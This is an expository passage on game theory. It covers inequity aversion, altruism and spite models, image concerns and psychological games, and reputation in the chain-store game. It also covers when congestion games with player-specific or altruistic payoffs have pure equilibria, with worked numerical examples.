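Larger groups with higher returns can tolerate some free riders. With ten players and *a* = 0.75, four players who never contribute are enough to force everyone to zero, but three are not. Whether the other seven can then sustain contributions depends on their envy. There is an equilibrium in which they all contribute if

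*k*/(*n* − 1) < (*a* + β − 1)/(α + β)

for each of them. With α = β = 0.8, the right-hand side is about 0.344, just above the 0.333 on the left. If α rises to 1, the right-hand side falls to about 0.306, and each contributor would do better by withdrawing.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in this game under Ockenfels and Bolton's model. Fehr and Schmidt point out that in that model a small departure from equality causes almost no discomfort, so complete free riding is the only equilibrium for every *a* below 1. Suppose two players who each have £10 contribute everything, with *a* = 0.75, and one holds back a small amount *d*. He gains 0.25*d* in money. If his discomfort is proportional to the square of his distance from an equal share, it is proportional to *d*² when *d* is small, so the gain exceeds the discomfort if *d* is small enough. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula the guilt is β*d*,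 which exceeds the gain whenever β is above 0.25. This difference between the models may disappear if players can only cooperate fully or not at all, since then no departure from equality is small.

Envy has the opposite effect if players can punish one another after seeing the contributions. Suppose the four players with £10 each can now pay 20p to take £1 away from someone. A selfish player would never pay this, so the threat has to come from somebody who resents the free rider. Suppose one player, the enforcer, has β of at least 0.6 and α above 1.5, and the other three are selfish. If one of those three contributes nothing, the enforcer pays £2.50 to take £12.50 from him, which leaves them both with £9.50. He would have £16 if he contributed, so he contributes. The enforcer's threat is credible because each £1 reduction in the punishment would save her 20p but leave her a further 80p behind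 him.

With punishment, one sufficiently envious player can sustain an equilibrium in which everyone contributes fully, even if the other three players are selfish. An equilibrium with no contributions also remains. Without punishment, a single selfish player could lead three fair-minded players to contribute nothing.

In some markets, envy and guilt make no difference. Fehr and Schmidt considered several sellers competing to trade with one buyer. Each seller offers the buyer a share of the gains from trade, and the buyer accepts or rejects the highest offer. In equilibrium, whatever the players' values of α and β, at least two sellers offer all the gains and the buyer accepts. A seller who hates inequality can't prevent it by refusing to bid, because another seller will trade anyway, and outbidding the others at least puts her ahead of them. Her dislike of inequality would matter if she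 could destroy the gains on her own after winning.

### When regard depends on the other person

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula or with a fixed altruistic weight, a player's regard for another does not depend on what sort of person the other is or what they meant to do. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, made it depend on the other person's type. Each player has a coefficient *t* between −1 and 1, which is negative for spite and positive for altruism. The weight that player *i* puts on player *j*'s payoff is

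(*t*ᵢ + λ*t*ⱼ)/(1 + λ)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much people adjust to the character of the person they are dealing with. When λ is 0, this is the linear model. When λ is 1, the weight is the average of the two coefficients.

Take λ = 1 and a player with *t* = 0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma. If she knows the other player also has *t* = 0.8, her weight is 0.8 and she cooperates. If she knows the other player has *t* = −0.4, her weight falls to 0.2 and both defect. The equilibrium changes even though her own *t* is the same. With λ = 0, she would have cooperated with either player.

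People usually don't know each other's coefficients and have to infer them from behaviour. An action can therefore reveal a player's type and change how others feel about them. A greedy demand in bargaining suggests that the person making it is spiteful, so even an altruist may refuse it. Levine found that bargaining data did not fit a λ of 0. The game is still a Harsanyi Bayesian game, so the standard existence theorems apply.

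In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, regard depends on intentions instead. People want to help those who mean to treat them well and hurt those who mean to treat them badly. In Levine's restatement, the weight a player puts on the other's payoff is γ times the difference between what the player gets and a "fair amount", which lies between the best and worst efficient payoffs the other could have given them. In Rabin's model, γ depends on the game in a complicated way, but for a rough illustration we can hold it constant and set the fair amount halfway between those two payoffs.

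If both players expect mutual cooperation, Column gives Row 3 but could have given 0. That is 1.5 above the midpoint of those two payoffs, so Row's weight on Column's payoff is 1.5γ. As in the linear model, Row cooperates if the weight is at least 2/3, so γ must be at least 4/9. If both expect mutual defection, Column gives Row 1 but could have given 5. That is 2 below the midpoint, so the weight is −2γ and Row defects. When γ ≥ 4/9, the same two players therefore have both equilibria, and each values the other's payoff positively in the first and negatively in the second.

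The weight depends on what the players believe about each other's plans, so an outcome no longer has one fixed utility, and Nash's proof does not cover the model as it stands. Rabin's version also applies only to two players who move at the same time. Fehr and Schmidt note that if it is applied to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, it has an equilibrium where the second player cooperates even after the first defects. Almost nobody did that in experiments. Later models of reciprocity avoid the problem.

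Fehr and Schmidt argue that α and β can account for intentions indirectly, since people usually judge intentions by whether the result is fair. That works as long as somebody chose the result. They report an experiment by Sally Blount in which the lowest offer people would accept was higher when a person made the offer than when a random device did. An α measured in one situation may therefore be too high or too low for another, and an equilibrium calculated from it may be wrong.

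### Caring about happiness instead of money

So far, players have cared about each other's material payoffs, but a parent usually cares whether a child is happy, and an envious person may resent a rival's happiness more than the rival's salary. Utilities then depend on other utilities, and the definition becomes circular. Suppose two rivals have

- *U*₁ = *x*₁ − *bU*₂
- *U*₂ = *x*₂ − *cU*₁

where *b* and *c* are positive. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *U*₁(1 − *bc*) = *x*₁ − *bx*₂, so

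*U*₁ = (*x*₁ − *bx*₂)/(1 − *bc*)

If *bc* is less than 1, the denominator is positive and does not affect player 1's choices, so player 1 behaves like someone in the linear model who puts a weight of −*b* on the other's material payoff. The same holds for altruists, with the signs reversed. Two people who put a weight of 0.7 on each other's happiness therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, just as they would if they put that weight on each other's money.

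If *bc* equals 1, the equations generally have no solution. With *b* = *c* = 1, for example, they require *U*₁ + *U*₂ to equal both *x*₁ and *x*₂. No utilities satisfy the equations when one prisoner gets 5 and the other 0, while infinitely many do when both get the same amount. Nash's theorem doesn't apply here because the game has no definite utilities.

If *bc* is greater than 1, a solution exists but reverses each player's ranking of outcomes. With *b* = *c* = 2, player 1's utility is (2*x*₂ − *x*₁)/3, which rises when the rival gets richer and falls when player 1 does. Each prisoner would then cooperate whatever the other did, supposedly out of intense hatred, which is hard to believe as psychology. If each rival kept revising their own utility in response to the other's, any error in player 1's utility would quadruple with each full round, so their feelings would never settle at the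 solution.

With more players, let *P* be the matrix of weights, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight player *i* puts on player *j*'s utility, and the diagonal is zero. The equations become *U* = *x* + *PU*, and the solution is

*U* = (*I* − *P*)⁻¹*x*

where *I* is the identity matrix. There is exactly one solution if and only if *I* − *P* has an inverse. That is not enough to rule out reversed rankings, since it also holds when *bc* is greater than 1. It is sufficient that the absolute values of the weights in each row sum to less than 1, a condition Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2026), in *The pursuit of happiness*, impose so that nobody's happiness falls as payoffs rise. The solution is then the sum of an infinite series, (*I* + *P* + *P*² + …)*x*, in which each term adds a weaker round of feedback.

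This condition is slightly too strict because it depends on the units of utility. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.2, the first row fails, although *bc* is only 0.6. Multiplying player 2's utility numbers by four changes the weights to 0.75 and 0.8, and both rows then meet the condition. It is enough that some choice of units works for every row, which is equivalent to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute weights being below 1. The matrix *I* − *P* then has a "dominant diagonal". *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses the theory of such matrices to study when interdependent utilities determine a unique utility for each person over allocations, and extends the theory to an infinite line of generations who care about one another.

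The later terms of the series can link people who have no direct feelings about each other. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.5 on Bob's utility, Bob puts 0.5 on Carol's, and Carol cares only about her own payoff. Then Ann's utility is her own payoff plus half of Bob's and a quarter of Carol's. If both weights are −0.5 instead, Ann resents Bob's payoff but puts a weight of +0.25 on Carol's, because a higher payoff for Carol lowers Bob's utility.

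All these models need a common scale for the players' utilities, although Nash's theorem does not. If Row puts a weight of 0.5 on Column's utility, doubling all of Column's utility numbers has the same effect as raising that weight to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, this changes Row from a moderate altruist into an unconditional cooperator. Rescaling the players' final utilities, after these weights have been applied, doesn't change the equilibria. Dziewulski and Wozny (2026) avoid adding up utilities by describing an altruist as a rule that derives the altruist's preferences from the other person's.

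The weights may also change. In a model by Princepe and colleagues, each person gradually adjusts how much they care about others in whichever direction makes them happier, but caring reduces the enjoyment they get from their own payoff. People with high payoffs tend to end up selfish because they have the most enjoyment to lose. Spite can arise only if someone's baseline happiness is negative. The games settle at some outcomes that are Nash equilibria for selfish players and some that are not.

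## How does concern for reputation change the equilibria?

A shopkeeper may return a lost wallet because a reputation for honesty attracts customers, or because she likes people to think her honest. If she wants customers, other people's opinions matter to her only through the money they bring in later. That money can be included in the payoffs of a longer game, and the usual existence theorems apply. If she enjoys the good opinion for itself, her utility includes an image term that depends on what observers believe about her. What they infer from a returned wallet depends on who they expect to return one, so the value of returning it depends on the equilibrium.

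### Giving in order to look generous

Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) studies people who differ in generosity and want others to think them generous. In a simple version of the model, each person chooses whether to give to a good cause. Giving costs *c* and brings a private satisfaction of *v*, which measures the person's generosity and is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across people. Observers see who gives but not anyone's *v*. Each person also gets *m* times the observers' average estimate of their *v*.

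If giving is worthwhile for one person, it is worthwhile for anyone more generous, so there is a cutoff *v*\* above which people give. Givers then have an average generosity of (1 + *v*\*)/2 and everyone else has an average of *v*\*/2. The difference is always 1/2, so giving improves a person's image by *m*/2. Someone exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, which means that *v*\* − *c* + *m*/2 = 0, or

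*v*\* = *c* − *m*/2

With *c* = 0.8 and no concern for image, the cutoff is 0.8 and 20% of people give. Raising concern for image to *m* = 0.4 lowers the cutoff to 0.6, and 40% give.

The payoffs of this game can't be fixed in advance, because they depend on observers' estimates of *v*, which depend on who gives. When the most generous 20% give, observers estimate a giver's *v* at 0.9, which is worth 0.36 to the giver. When the most generous 40% give, the estimate is 0.8, which is worth 0.32. The analyst therefore has to find the payoffs and the equilibrium together, which is easy here because the estimates for givers and non-givers fall by the same amount as more people give.

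With other distributions, the two estimates move by different amounts. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a population with density 2*v*, in which generous people are common and very selfish ones are rare. The gap between the two averages is then (2/3)/(1 + *v*\*), which grows as more people give, because the remaining non-givers look worse and worse. Suppose that *c* = 1.9 and *m* = 3. Without the image term nobody would give, since the cost exceeds even the most generous person's satisfaction. With it, there are three equilibria:

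| Cutoff | Share who give | Dynamically stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.13 | 98% | No |
| 0.77 | 41% | Yes |

The last column assumes that people keep reconsidering their choice in light of how many currently give, and that observers update their estimates to match. If everyone gives and 1% stop, they soon start again, because people think so badly of non-givers. If 3% stop, the stigma weakens enough for others to stop as well, and giving falls to 41%. Universal giving is therefore stable, but only against very small disturbances. (Bénabou and Tirole describe the equilibrium with more giving as the one in which some people abstain. Their formula gives the opposite.)

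Universal giving also depends on what people would think of someone who did not give. Everyone gives in that equilibrium, so people cannot learn from experience what non-givers are like. Bénabou and Tirole's assumptions imply that observers would think a non-giver was the least generous person possible. If observers instead thought a non-giver was averagely generous, giving would not improve anyone's image and universal giving would not be an equilibrium.

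Excuses have a similar effect. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of an emergency that prevents them from giving, and observers can't tell who had one. If everyone without an emergency gave, the people who didn't give would be as generous on average as those who did, so not giving would carry no stigma. With the numbers above, the equilibria in which almost everyone gives disappear, leaving only one in which about 37% give.

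Bénabou and Tirole conclude that several equilibria are most likely where most people behave well and mainly want to avoid looking like one of the few who do not. For this reason, they expect crime to vary widely between otherwise similar places. Heroic acts tend to have a single equilibrium because few people perform them, and each additional hero makes being one less of a distinction.

### When some people care more about their image

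So far everyone has had the same *m*. If some people care more about their image than others, a large gift may come from a generous person or a vain one. Bénabou and Tirole analyse this in a version where people choose how much to give, and generosity and concern for image are independent and normally distributed.

In the simplest case, a person gives *v* + *mr*, where *r* is the amount by which observers raise their estimate of *v* for each extra pound given. The more *m* varies, the less a gift reveals, so *r* must satisfy

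*r* = Var(*v*)/(Var(*v*) + *r*²Var(*m*))

If everyone has the same *m*, then *r* = 1 and observers can work out each person's generosity exactly. If *m* has twice the standard deviation of *v*, then *r* = 0.5. If a charity then publishes its donors' names and this makes everyone's *m* five times as large, observers become more suspicious and *r* falls to 0.2. The part of giving due to image is proportional to *mr*, so it only doubles. When publicity is high, image-driven giving grows roughly with the cube root of publicity.

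Payment can spoil the signal in the same way, because observers then suspect that people give for the money. In an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, which Bénabou and Tirole cite, 52% of women were willing to become blood donors without payment, but only 30% for about $7. When they could pass the money to a charity, 53% were willing. Men's willingness changed little. Bénabou and Tirole can explain this difference between men and women by assuming that women care more about appearing compassionate. The result for women is hard to explain if utility depends only on money and the good done, since a reward should then make giving more attractive.

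### Psychological games

In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which utility can depend on beliefs as well as actions. Matthew Rabin's model of kindness, in which regard depends on intentions, applies their theory. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions for a psychological Nash equilibrium. All the players' beliefs about one another's strategies and beliefs must be correct, and it must be impossible for any player to gain by changing strategy alone while those beliefs stay fixed.

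Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game if utilities change continuously with beliefs. If everyone correctly expects any given combination of mixed strategies, their beliefs are fixed, so every outcome has a definite utility and each player has ordinary best responses. Nash's fixed-point argument then applies because continuity ensures that a limit of best responses is itself a best response, even though beliefs change along with the strategies.

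The original theory let a player's utility depend only on that player's own beliefs at the start of the game. This is too narrow for image, which depends on what other people believe after seeing an action. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) allows utility to depend on updated beliefs and on other people's beliefs, and proves that an equilibrium still exists when utility is continuous. In the proof, players must first choose every action with at least some tiny probability, so that every history of play has a positive chance of occurring. As these minimum probabilities shrink to zero, a sequence of the resulting equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

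Even when only one person acts and his tastes stay the same, a game can have several equilibria. In an example that Battigalli and Dufwenberg adapt from the 1989 paper, Bob chooses to be bold or timid, while Ann only forms an opinion about what he will do. If Ann thinks he will be bold with probability *p*, being bold is worth 2 − *p* to him and being timid is worth 3(1 − *p*). If she is sure he will be bold, he gets 1 from being bold and 0 from being timid, so he is bold. If she is sure he will be timid, he gets 2 from being bold and 3 from being timid, so he is timid. In a third equilibrium, *p* is 1/2 and he is indifferent.

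In another of their examples, a player dislikes letting people down. Ann can end the game with 1 each, or trust Bob, who then either shares, giving each of them 2, or grabs 4 and leaves her nothing. If he grabs, guilt lowers his payoff by 5 times the probability he thinks Ann gave to his sharing. If he thinks she was certain he would share, grabbing is worth −1 to him, so he shares. If he thinks she was certain he would grab, grabbing is worth 4, so he would grab and she does better to end the game. Both outcomes are equilibria, as is a third in which Ann ends the game and Bob would be indifferent between sharing and grabbing. Battigalli and Dufwenberg argue that Bob can rule out the two equilibria in which Ann doesn't trust him. She would trust him only if she thought he was at least 50% likely to share, so if she does, grabbing is worth at most 1.5 to him and he shares. This argument assumes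 that Bob sees her trust as deliberate, though it could have been a mistake.

Some psychological games have no pure equilibrium even when only one person acts. The survey *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) quotes a 1989 example of a woman who sends either flowers or chocolates and enjoys surprising the recipient. If he expects flowers, she prefers to send chocolates, and vice versa. In the only equilibrium, she sends each with probability 1/2. No payoff table could reproduce this, because in an ordinary finite game with a single active player, the action with the highest payoff is always a pure equilibrium.

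When a small change in beliefs can make utility jump, there may be no equilibrium. In *Language-based Games*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013) describe a man, also called Bob, who wants his marriage proposal to surprise Alice. His utility is 1 if he proposes when she does not expect it, or waits when she does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that Alice "expects" a proposal only if she is certain of it. If Bob plans to propose, she expects it and he would rather wait. If he plans to wait, she does not expect it and he would rather propose. Choosing at random doesn't help, because Alice is then uncertain, so she does not expect the proposal and Bob strictly prefers to make it.

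Bob would have had an equilibrium if his utility had changed gradually with Alice's expectation. Suppose proposing is worth 1 − *p* to him and waiting is worth *p*, where *p* is the probability she assigns to a proposal. He is then indifferent when *p* is 1/2. Whether an equilibrium exists here depends on whether people hold beliefs by degrees or sort them into a few categories, as Bjorndahl and colleagues think they often do.

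### What observers can see

In a psychological game, equilibria can depend on what observers learn after the last move, even if nobody can act on it. The survey by Battigalli and Dufwenberg describes a model of this kind by Martin Dufwenberg and Martin A. Dufwenberg. In the experiment they model, a person rolls a die in private and reports the result. A report of one to five pays that number of pounds, and a six counts as zero. The person dislikes being suspected of exaggerating, so their utility falls by *k* times the average amount an observer thinks they exaggerated.

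Complete honesty is not an equilibrium, because an observer who expects it would believe a false report of five. Everyone reporting five is not an equilibrium either if *k* is above 2. The observer would suspect an average exaggeration of 2.5, so a person who reports five would get less than zero and do better by reporting zero. An equilibrium always exists, but when *k* is above 2, some people must lie in it and not everyone can report five. If the observer could see the die, anyone with *k* above 1 would tell the truth.

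The same survey gives a version of Douglas Bernheim's 1994 model of conformity, which resembles the coat game with many shades. People's favourite shades are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the fashionable taste is 1. Each person loses the square of the distance between their coat and their favourite shade, plus the square of the distance between 1 and the taste that others attribute to them. Everybody wearing shade 1 is an equilibrium if observers attribute an extreme taste, 0 or 2, to anyone who wears something else. Even people with extreme tastes lose no more than 1 by conforming, while anyone who deviates loses at least 1 in status. If everyone's true taste later became known, hiding it would be pointless and all would wear their favourite shade.

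### Fashion cycles

In Bernheim's model everyone wants to appear to have the same taste, but in fashion some people may want to stand apart and others may want to be mistaken for them. Pesendorfer's *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (1995) models clothes as a signal in a "dating game". A single designer can create a new design at a fixed cost and then produce copies for free. At first the price is high and only "high types", such as the wealthy, buy the design. The designer then lowers the price to sell to others, so owning the design reveals less about the owner as it spreads. Once enough people have it, a new design becomes profitable and the cycle restarts.

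The signal loses value as more low types own the design. Suppose half the population are high types, all of whom own the design, and that being taken for a high type with certainty is worth £90. If no one else owns the design, it is worth £90. Once half of the low types own it too, only two in three owners are high types, so it is worth two thirds of £90, or £60. If the high types could move to a new design that low types did not buy, the new design would be worth £90.

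Fashions never stop changing in this model, but the players are in equilibrium throughout. Everyone expects the cycle, and at each stage no buyer can gain by buying earlier or later, and the designer cannot gain by changing the schedule. By contrast, the conformist and the individualist who take turns changing coats are not in equilibrium, because each would regret their choice as soon as the other moved.

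*Fashion Cycles in Economics* (Coelho, Klein and McClure 2004) objects that Pesendorfer's model lacks factual relevance and that it is unclear what the model is meant to explain. Pesendorfer replied by restating how prices fall and signals weaken. Even if the critics are right about real clothes, the model shows that perpetual change can be an equilibrium.

A designer may not be necessary. In *Chunky Shoes* (2013), people range from conformists to nonconformists and care directly about how many others wear their style. Nonconformists adopt a new style first. As it spreads, it attracts people who are more conformist, and under some conditions it suddenly becomes widespread. Cycles can arise if people also have personal tastes in style. This is an ordinary game because utility depends on the number of wearers, not on what observers infer.

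### Reputation as an investment

A firm may want a reputation only for the profit it brings. In Reinhard Selten's chain-store game of 1978, a chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The payoffs in each town are:

| | Chain | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays out** | 5 | 1 |
| **Rival enters and chain shares the market** | 2 | 2 |
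| **Rival enters and chain fights** | 0 | 0 |

The chain would like to fight the first few rivals to deter the rest. In the twentieth and last town, there are no later rivals to deter, so the rival enters and the chain shares the market. Fighting in the nineteenth town can't change that outcome, so the chain shares the market there too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every rival enters and the chain earns 40. Selten called this a paradox because he found deterrence more convincing than this reasoning.

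In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found that deterrence can work when rivals are slightly unsure of the chain's values. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the chain is "tough", meaning it prefers fighting to sharing, and only the chain knows whether it is. In this Bayesian game, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight, because rivals may then think it is tough.

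A rival stays out if the chance of a fight is at least 50%. In the last town only a tough chain would fight, so the rival there stays out only if it thinks the chain is at least 50% likely to be tough. One town earlier, 25% is enough, because a tough chain always fights and an ordinary one fights just often enough to bring the chance of a fight to 50%. If a fight occurs, the probability that the chain is tough rises from 25% to 50%, which is just enough to deter the last rival. Each extra town halves the probability needed to deter a rival, so that probability is (1/2)ⁿ with *n* towns left.

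With seven towns left, the threshold is about 0.8%, which is below 1%, so the rivals in the first 14 towns stay out even though the chain has never fought. The fifteenth rival enters, and an ordinary chain fights with a probability of about 31%. If it fights, the next rival stays out two-thirds of the time. An ordinary chain is therefore indifferent between fighting and not fighting, because it loses 2 by fighting in one town and has a two-thirds chance of gaining 3 in the next. It earns 82 on average over the whole game, compared with 40 when rivals know its values. With 100 towns, the first 94 rivals would stay out. In a long game, a very small doubt about one player's values can therefore change the equilibrium substantially.

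Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that such results don't depend on one particular equilibrium. They considered a patient player who faces a series of opponents who each play once. Suppose the chain game has no last town and there is a 1% chance that the chain always fights. A rival enters only if they think the chance of a fight is at most 1/2, so by Bayes' rule each fight at least doubles the probability that the chain always fights. Starting from 1%, the probability can double at most six times without exceeding 100%. A chain that always fights, including an ordinary chain imitating this behaviour, therefore faces at most six entries.

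Even if all six come at the start, the chain's average payoff per town is at least 5δ⁶, where δ is the weight it gives to each town relative to the one before. With δ = 0.99, that is about 4.7 out of a possible 5. The chain earns at least this much in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always imitate the fighter. Without the 1% doubt, there would also be an equilibrium in which every rival enters and the chain earns 2 in each town. The bound may fail if the same patient rival keeps returning, because that rival may accept losses to test the chain.

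The chain's reputation is secure partly because everyone can see whether it fights. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that such reputations eventually fade when others can observe a player's actions only imperfectly. Suppose a restaurant that takes care serves a good meal 90% of the time, and a careless one 70% of the time. Customers see only the meals. They are 99% sure that the owner is committed to taking care, and they expect her to be careless if she isn't committed. One bad meal lowers their confidence only to about 97%, so an owner who cares only about profit is tempted to be careless. But if she keeps doing so, the bad meals add up, and after about thirty meals customers would typically be only about 50% sure.

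More generally, an owner who is not committed can't keep her reputation forever. If customers remained convinced that she was committed, a bad meal would hardly change their opinion, so she would cut corners, and they would gradually learn from her record that she wasn't committed. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed that customers' belief that she is committed tends to zero in every Nash equilibrium, and that play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which they know her values. Their theorem assumes that customers can eventually use the results to tell different patterns of behaviour apart, and that a committed owner's behaviour would not be a best response for an ordinary one.

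This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which they extended to imperfect monitoring in 1992. A patient owner can profit from her reputation for a long time before it fades, and those early years make up most of her discounted profit. A reputation can last indefinitely if restaurants occasionally change hands without customers noticing, because the current owner could always be a new one who is committed to taking care.

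## When do differing preferences leave no equilibrium in pure strategies?

In a pure equilibrium, each player makes a definite choice, and nobody wants to change even after seeing what the others chose. In a mixed equilibrium, players choose at random and may want to change once they see the result. If two drivers each toss a coin to choose between two roads, they will sometimes end up on the same one, and each will wish they had taken the other. Some one-off choices are also hard to randomise, such as where a firm builds its factory or what a party puts in its manifesto.

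Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, and the conformist and the individualist choosing coats have no pure one. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) examines how often games lack a pure equilibrium when utilities are random. If *n* players have two actions each and all utilities are drawn independently, each of the 2ⁿ combinations of actions is an equilibrium with probability 1/2ⁿ, because every player's action must be the better of their two given what the others do. The average number of pure equilibria is therefore 1 for any number of players, but the number varies from game to game, and when there are many players about 37% of games have none.

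Pradelski and Tarbush also consider players whose utilities are their own random draws plus λ times the average of everyone's draws. For any fixed λ above zero, which gives players at least a little common interest, the probability of a pure equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of players grows. If λ is 0, tastes are unrelated, and a pure equilibrium is still more likely than not. If λ is −1, interests are directly opposed because the utilities always add up to zero, and the probability approaches 0 when everyone has at least three actions. Real games are not random draws, however, and some kinds always have a pure equilibrium.

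### Congestion games

Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973. Each player chooses one or more resources, such as the roads that make up a route to work. The delay on each resource depends only on how many people use it, and a player's total delay is the sum of the delays on the resources they chose. Rosenthal proved that a pure equilibrium always exists if all users of a resource face the same delay and each player cares only about their own total delay.

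His proof uses a potential function, which is a single function of everyone's strategies that rises whenever one player makes a self-improving change. Because drivers want less delay, it is easier here to use a potential that falls. For each resource *e*, add up the delay with one user, the delay with two users, and so on up to the current number of users *n*ₑ. Then add these sums together:

Φ = Σₑ [*d*ₑ(1) + *d*ₑ(2) + … + *d*ₑ(*n*ₑ)]

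Suppose four selfish drivers choose between two identical roads. The delay on a road is 4 minutes with one user, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four. If three drivers take one road and one takes the other, Φ is (4 + 8 + 9) + 4 = 25. When one of the three switches, her delay falls from 9 to 8, and Φ falls from 25 to 24. Whenever a driver switches, Φ changes by the same amount as her delay, because the switch removes her old delay from one road's sum and adds her new delay to the other's.

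Every improvement lowers Φ, and there are finitely many combinations of choices, so drivers who keep improving one at a time must eventually stop. They can stop only at a pure equilibrium, which in this example is the even split. The potential therefore proves both that an equilibrium exists and that the drivers will reach one whatever order they move in.

The argument works only if the second driver on a road adds 8 to the sum, no matter who that driver is. If one driver minds queues much more than another, the amount added depends on which of them is second.

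### Players with their own tastes

*Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) studies games in which players can value the same resource differently. Each player uses only one resource, and a player's payoff from a resource never rises as more players use it. These games generally have no potential function, but Milchtaich proved that they always have a pure equilibrium.

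The proof adds the players one at a time. Suppose those already present are in equilibrium, and a newcomer takes the resource that suits her best. Only the people she joins are worse off. If one of them now wants to leave, he moves to his best alternative, which may make somebody there want to leave, and so on. Throughout this chain, the resource that the latest mover chose has one more user than in the old equilibrium, and the others have the same number as before. Each mover therefore picks a resource when it is at its most crowded and the others are at their least crowded. Later moves can't make him regret the choice, so nobody moves twice and the chain ends.

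If all the players are present from the start, best responses can go round in a circle. Milchtaich gives a game of this kind, which we can picture as three colleagues choosing among three rooms. Each refuses to use one of the rooms and ranks the other possibilities as follows:

| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Room 3 alone | Room 2 alone | Room 2 shared | Room 3 shared |
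| **Bob** | Room 1 alone | Room 3 alone | Room 3 shared | Room 1 shared |
| **Carol** | Room 2 alone | Room 1 alone | Room 1 shared | Room 2 shared |

Suppose Ann starts in room 2, and Bob and Carol share room 1. Ann moves to room 3. Bob joins her there to get away from Carol, and Carol takes the empty room 2. Ann, who dislikes sharing room 3, joins Carol in room 2. Bob now returns to room 1, which is empty, and Carol follows him to get away from Ann. Everyone is back where they started, although each of them could have had their favourite room alone.

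The cycle depends on the order of moves. If Carol had moved before Bob after Ann's first step, she would have taken room 2, and all three would have got their favourite rooms. Milchtaich proved that from any starting point, some sequence of best responses leads to a pure equilibrium, so players who move one at a time in a sufficiently random order will reach one eventually. With only two resources, no order of moves can produce a cycle.

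A pure equilibrium may not exist if players also differ in how much they crowd one another. Milchtaich, who had feeding animals in mind, describes an experiment in which six sticklebacks divided themselves between the two ends of a tank in proportion to the food supplied at each, so that no fish could eat more by switching ends. His theorem implies that such an arrangement exists even if the fish like different foods. But some fish eat faster than others and so leave less for their neighbours, and with this added difference there may be no such arrangement.

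His counterexample has three players with weights of 1, 2 and 3, who choose among three resources. Each player has one resource that is never worth using, which leaves two options that we can call left and right. The first player always wants to go the opposite way from the third, the second from the first, and the third from the second. At least two players must go the same way, and one of them wants to oppose the other, so somebody always gains by switching. If the players differed only in their tastes or only in their weights, there would be a pure equilibrium.

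The restriction to one resource each also matters. When players choose routes of several roads, different tastes alone can remove every pure equilibrium, as *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* (2008) points out. But *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) restates a result that extends Milchtaich's guarantee to "matroid" games, such as those where each player picks any three of ten machines.

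In very large populations, Schmeidler's theorem still provides a pure equilibrium when people value the resources differently. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) points out that a pure equilibrium may not exist if a resource has a hard limit on its number of users, because utility jumps when the limit is reached. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) covers people who contribute unequally to congestion. These games generally have no potential function, but an equilibrium still exists under the paper's assumptions.

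### One altruist among selfish drivers

Milchtaich's theorem does not cover every difference in values, because some people may prefer the more crowded road. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with the two roads described above, on which one to four users have delays of 4, 8, 9 and 11. Three of the drivers are still selfish, but the fourth is a pure altruist who wants to minimise the total delay of all four. Every possible arrangement gives somebody a reason to move:

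| Selfish drivers on the altruist's road | Total delay | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | A selfish driver, whose delay falls from 9 to 8 |
| One | 32 | The altruist, who lowers the total to 31 |
| Two | 31 | A selfish driver, whose delay falls from 9 to 8 |
| Three | 44 | A selfish driver, whose delay falls from 11 to 4 |

At the even split, everyone has a delay of 8. If the altruist switches roads, three drivers have a delay of 9 and one has a delay of 4, which lowers the total from 32 to 31. A selfish driver on the crowded road then moves to the other road, which restores the even split, and the altruist switches again. If all four drivers were selfish, they would stay at the even split, and if all four were altruists, they would stay with three on one road and one on the other, where the total delay is lowest.

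Hoefer and Skopalik show that an altruist behaves like a selfish player with different delays. When she joins a road, she counts the whole increase in that road's total delay. The totals for one to four users are 4, 16, 27 and 44, so she acts as if the delays were 4, 12, 11 and 17. She prefers being the third user to being the second, because a third car hardly slows the other two. This violates the assumption in Milchtaich's theorem that players never prefer a more crowded road.

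No driver can gain more than one minute by leaving the even split, so all four would stay there if they didn't care about a minute. Game theorists call this an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone. Pradelski and Tarbush proved that in large games with independent random utilities, a pure ε-equilibrium almost certainly exists for any ε above zero. But a small ε is not enough in every game. In the coat game somebody can always gain 2, so ε would have to be at least 2.

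Hoefer and Skopalik also identify cases in which a pure equilibrium still exists when players are altruistic. If all players put the same weight *w* on other people's delays, the game has a potential function equal to (1 − *w*) times Rosenthal's potential plus *w* times the total delay. If each player uses one resource and delays are convex, meaning that each extra user adds at least as much delay as the one before, altruists always dislike crowding and Milchtaich's theorem applies. The delays in the example are not convex, since the second user adds 4 minutes and the third only 1.

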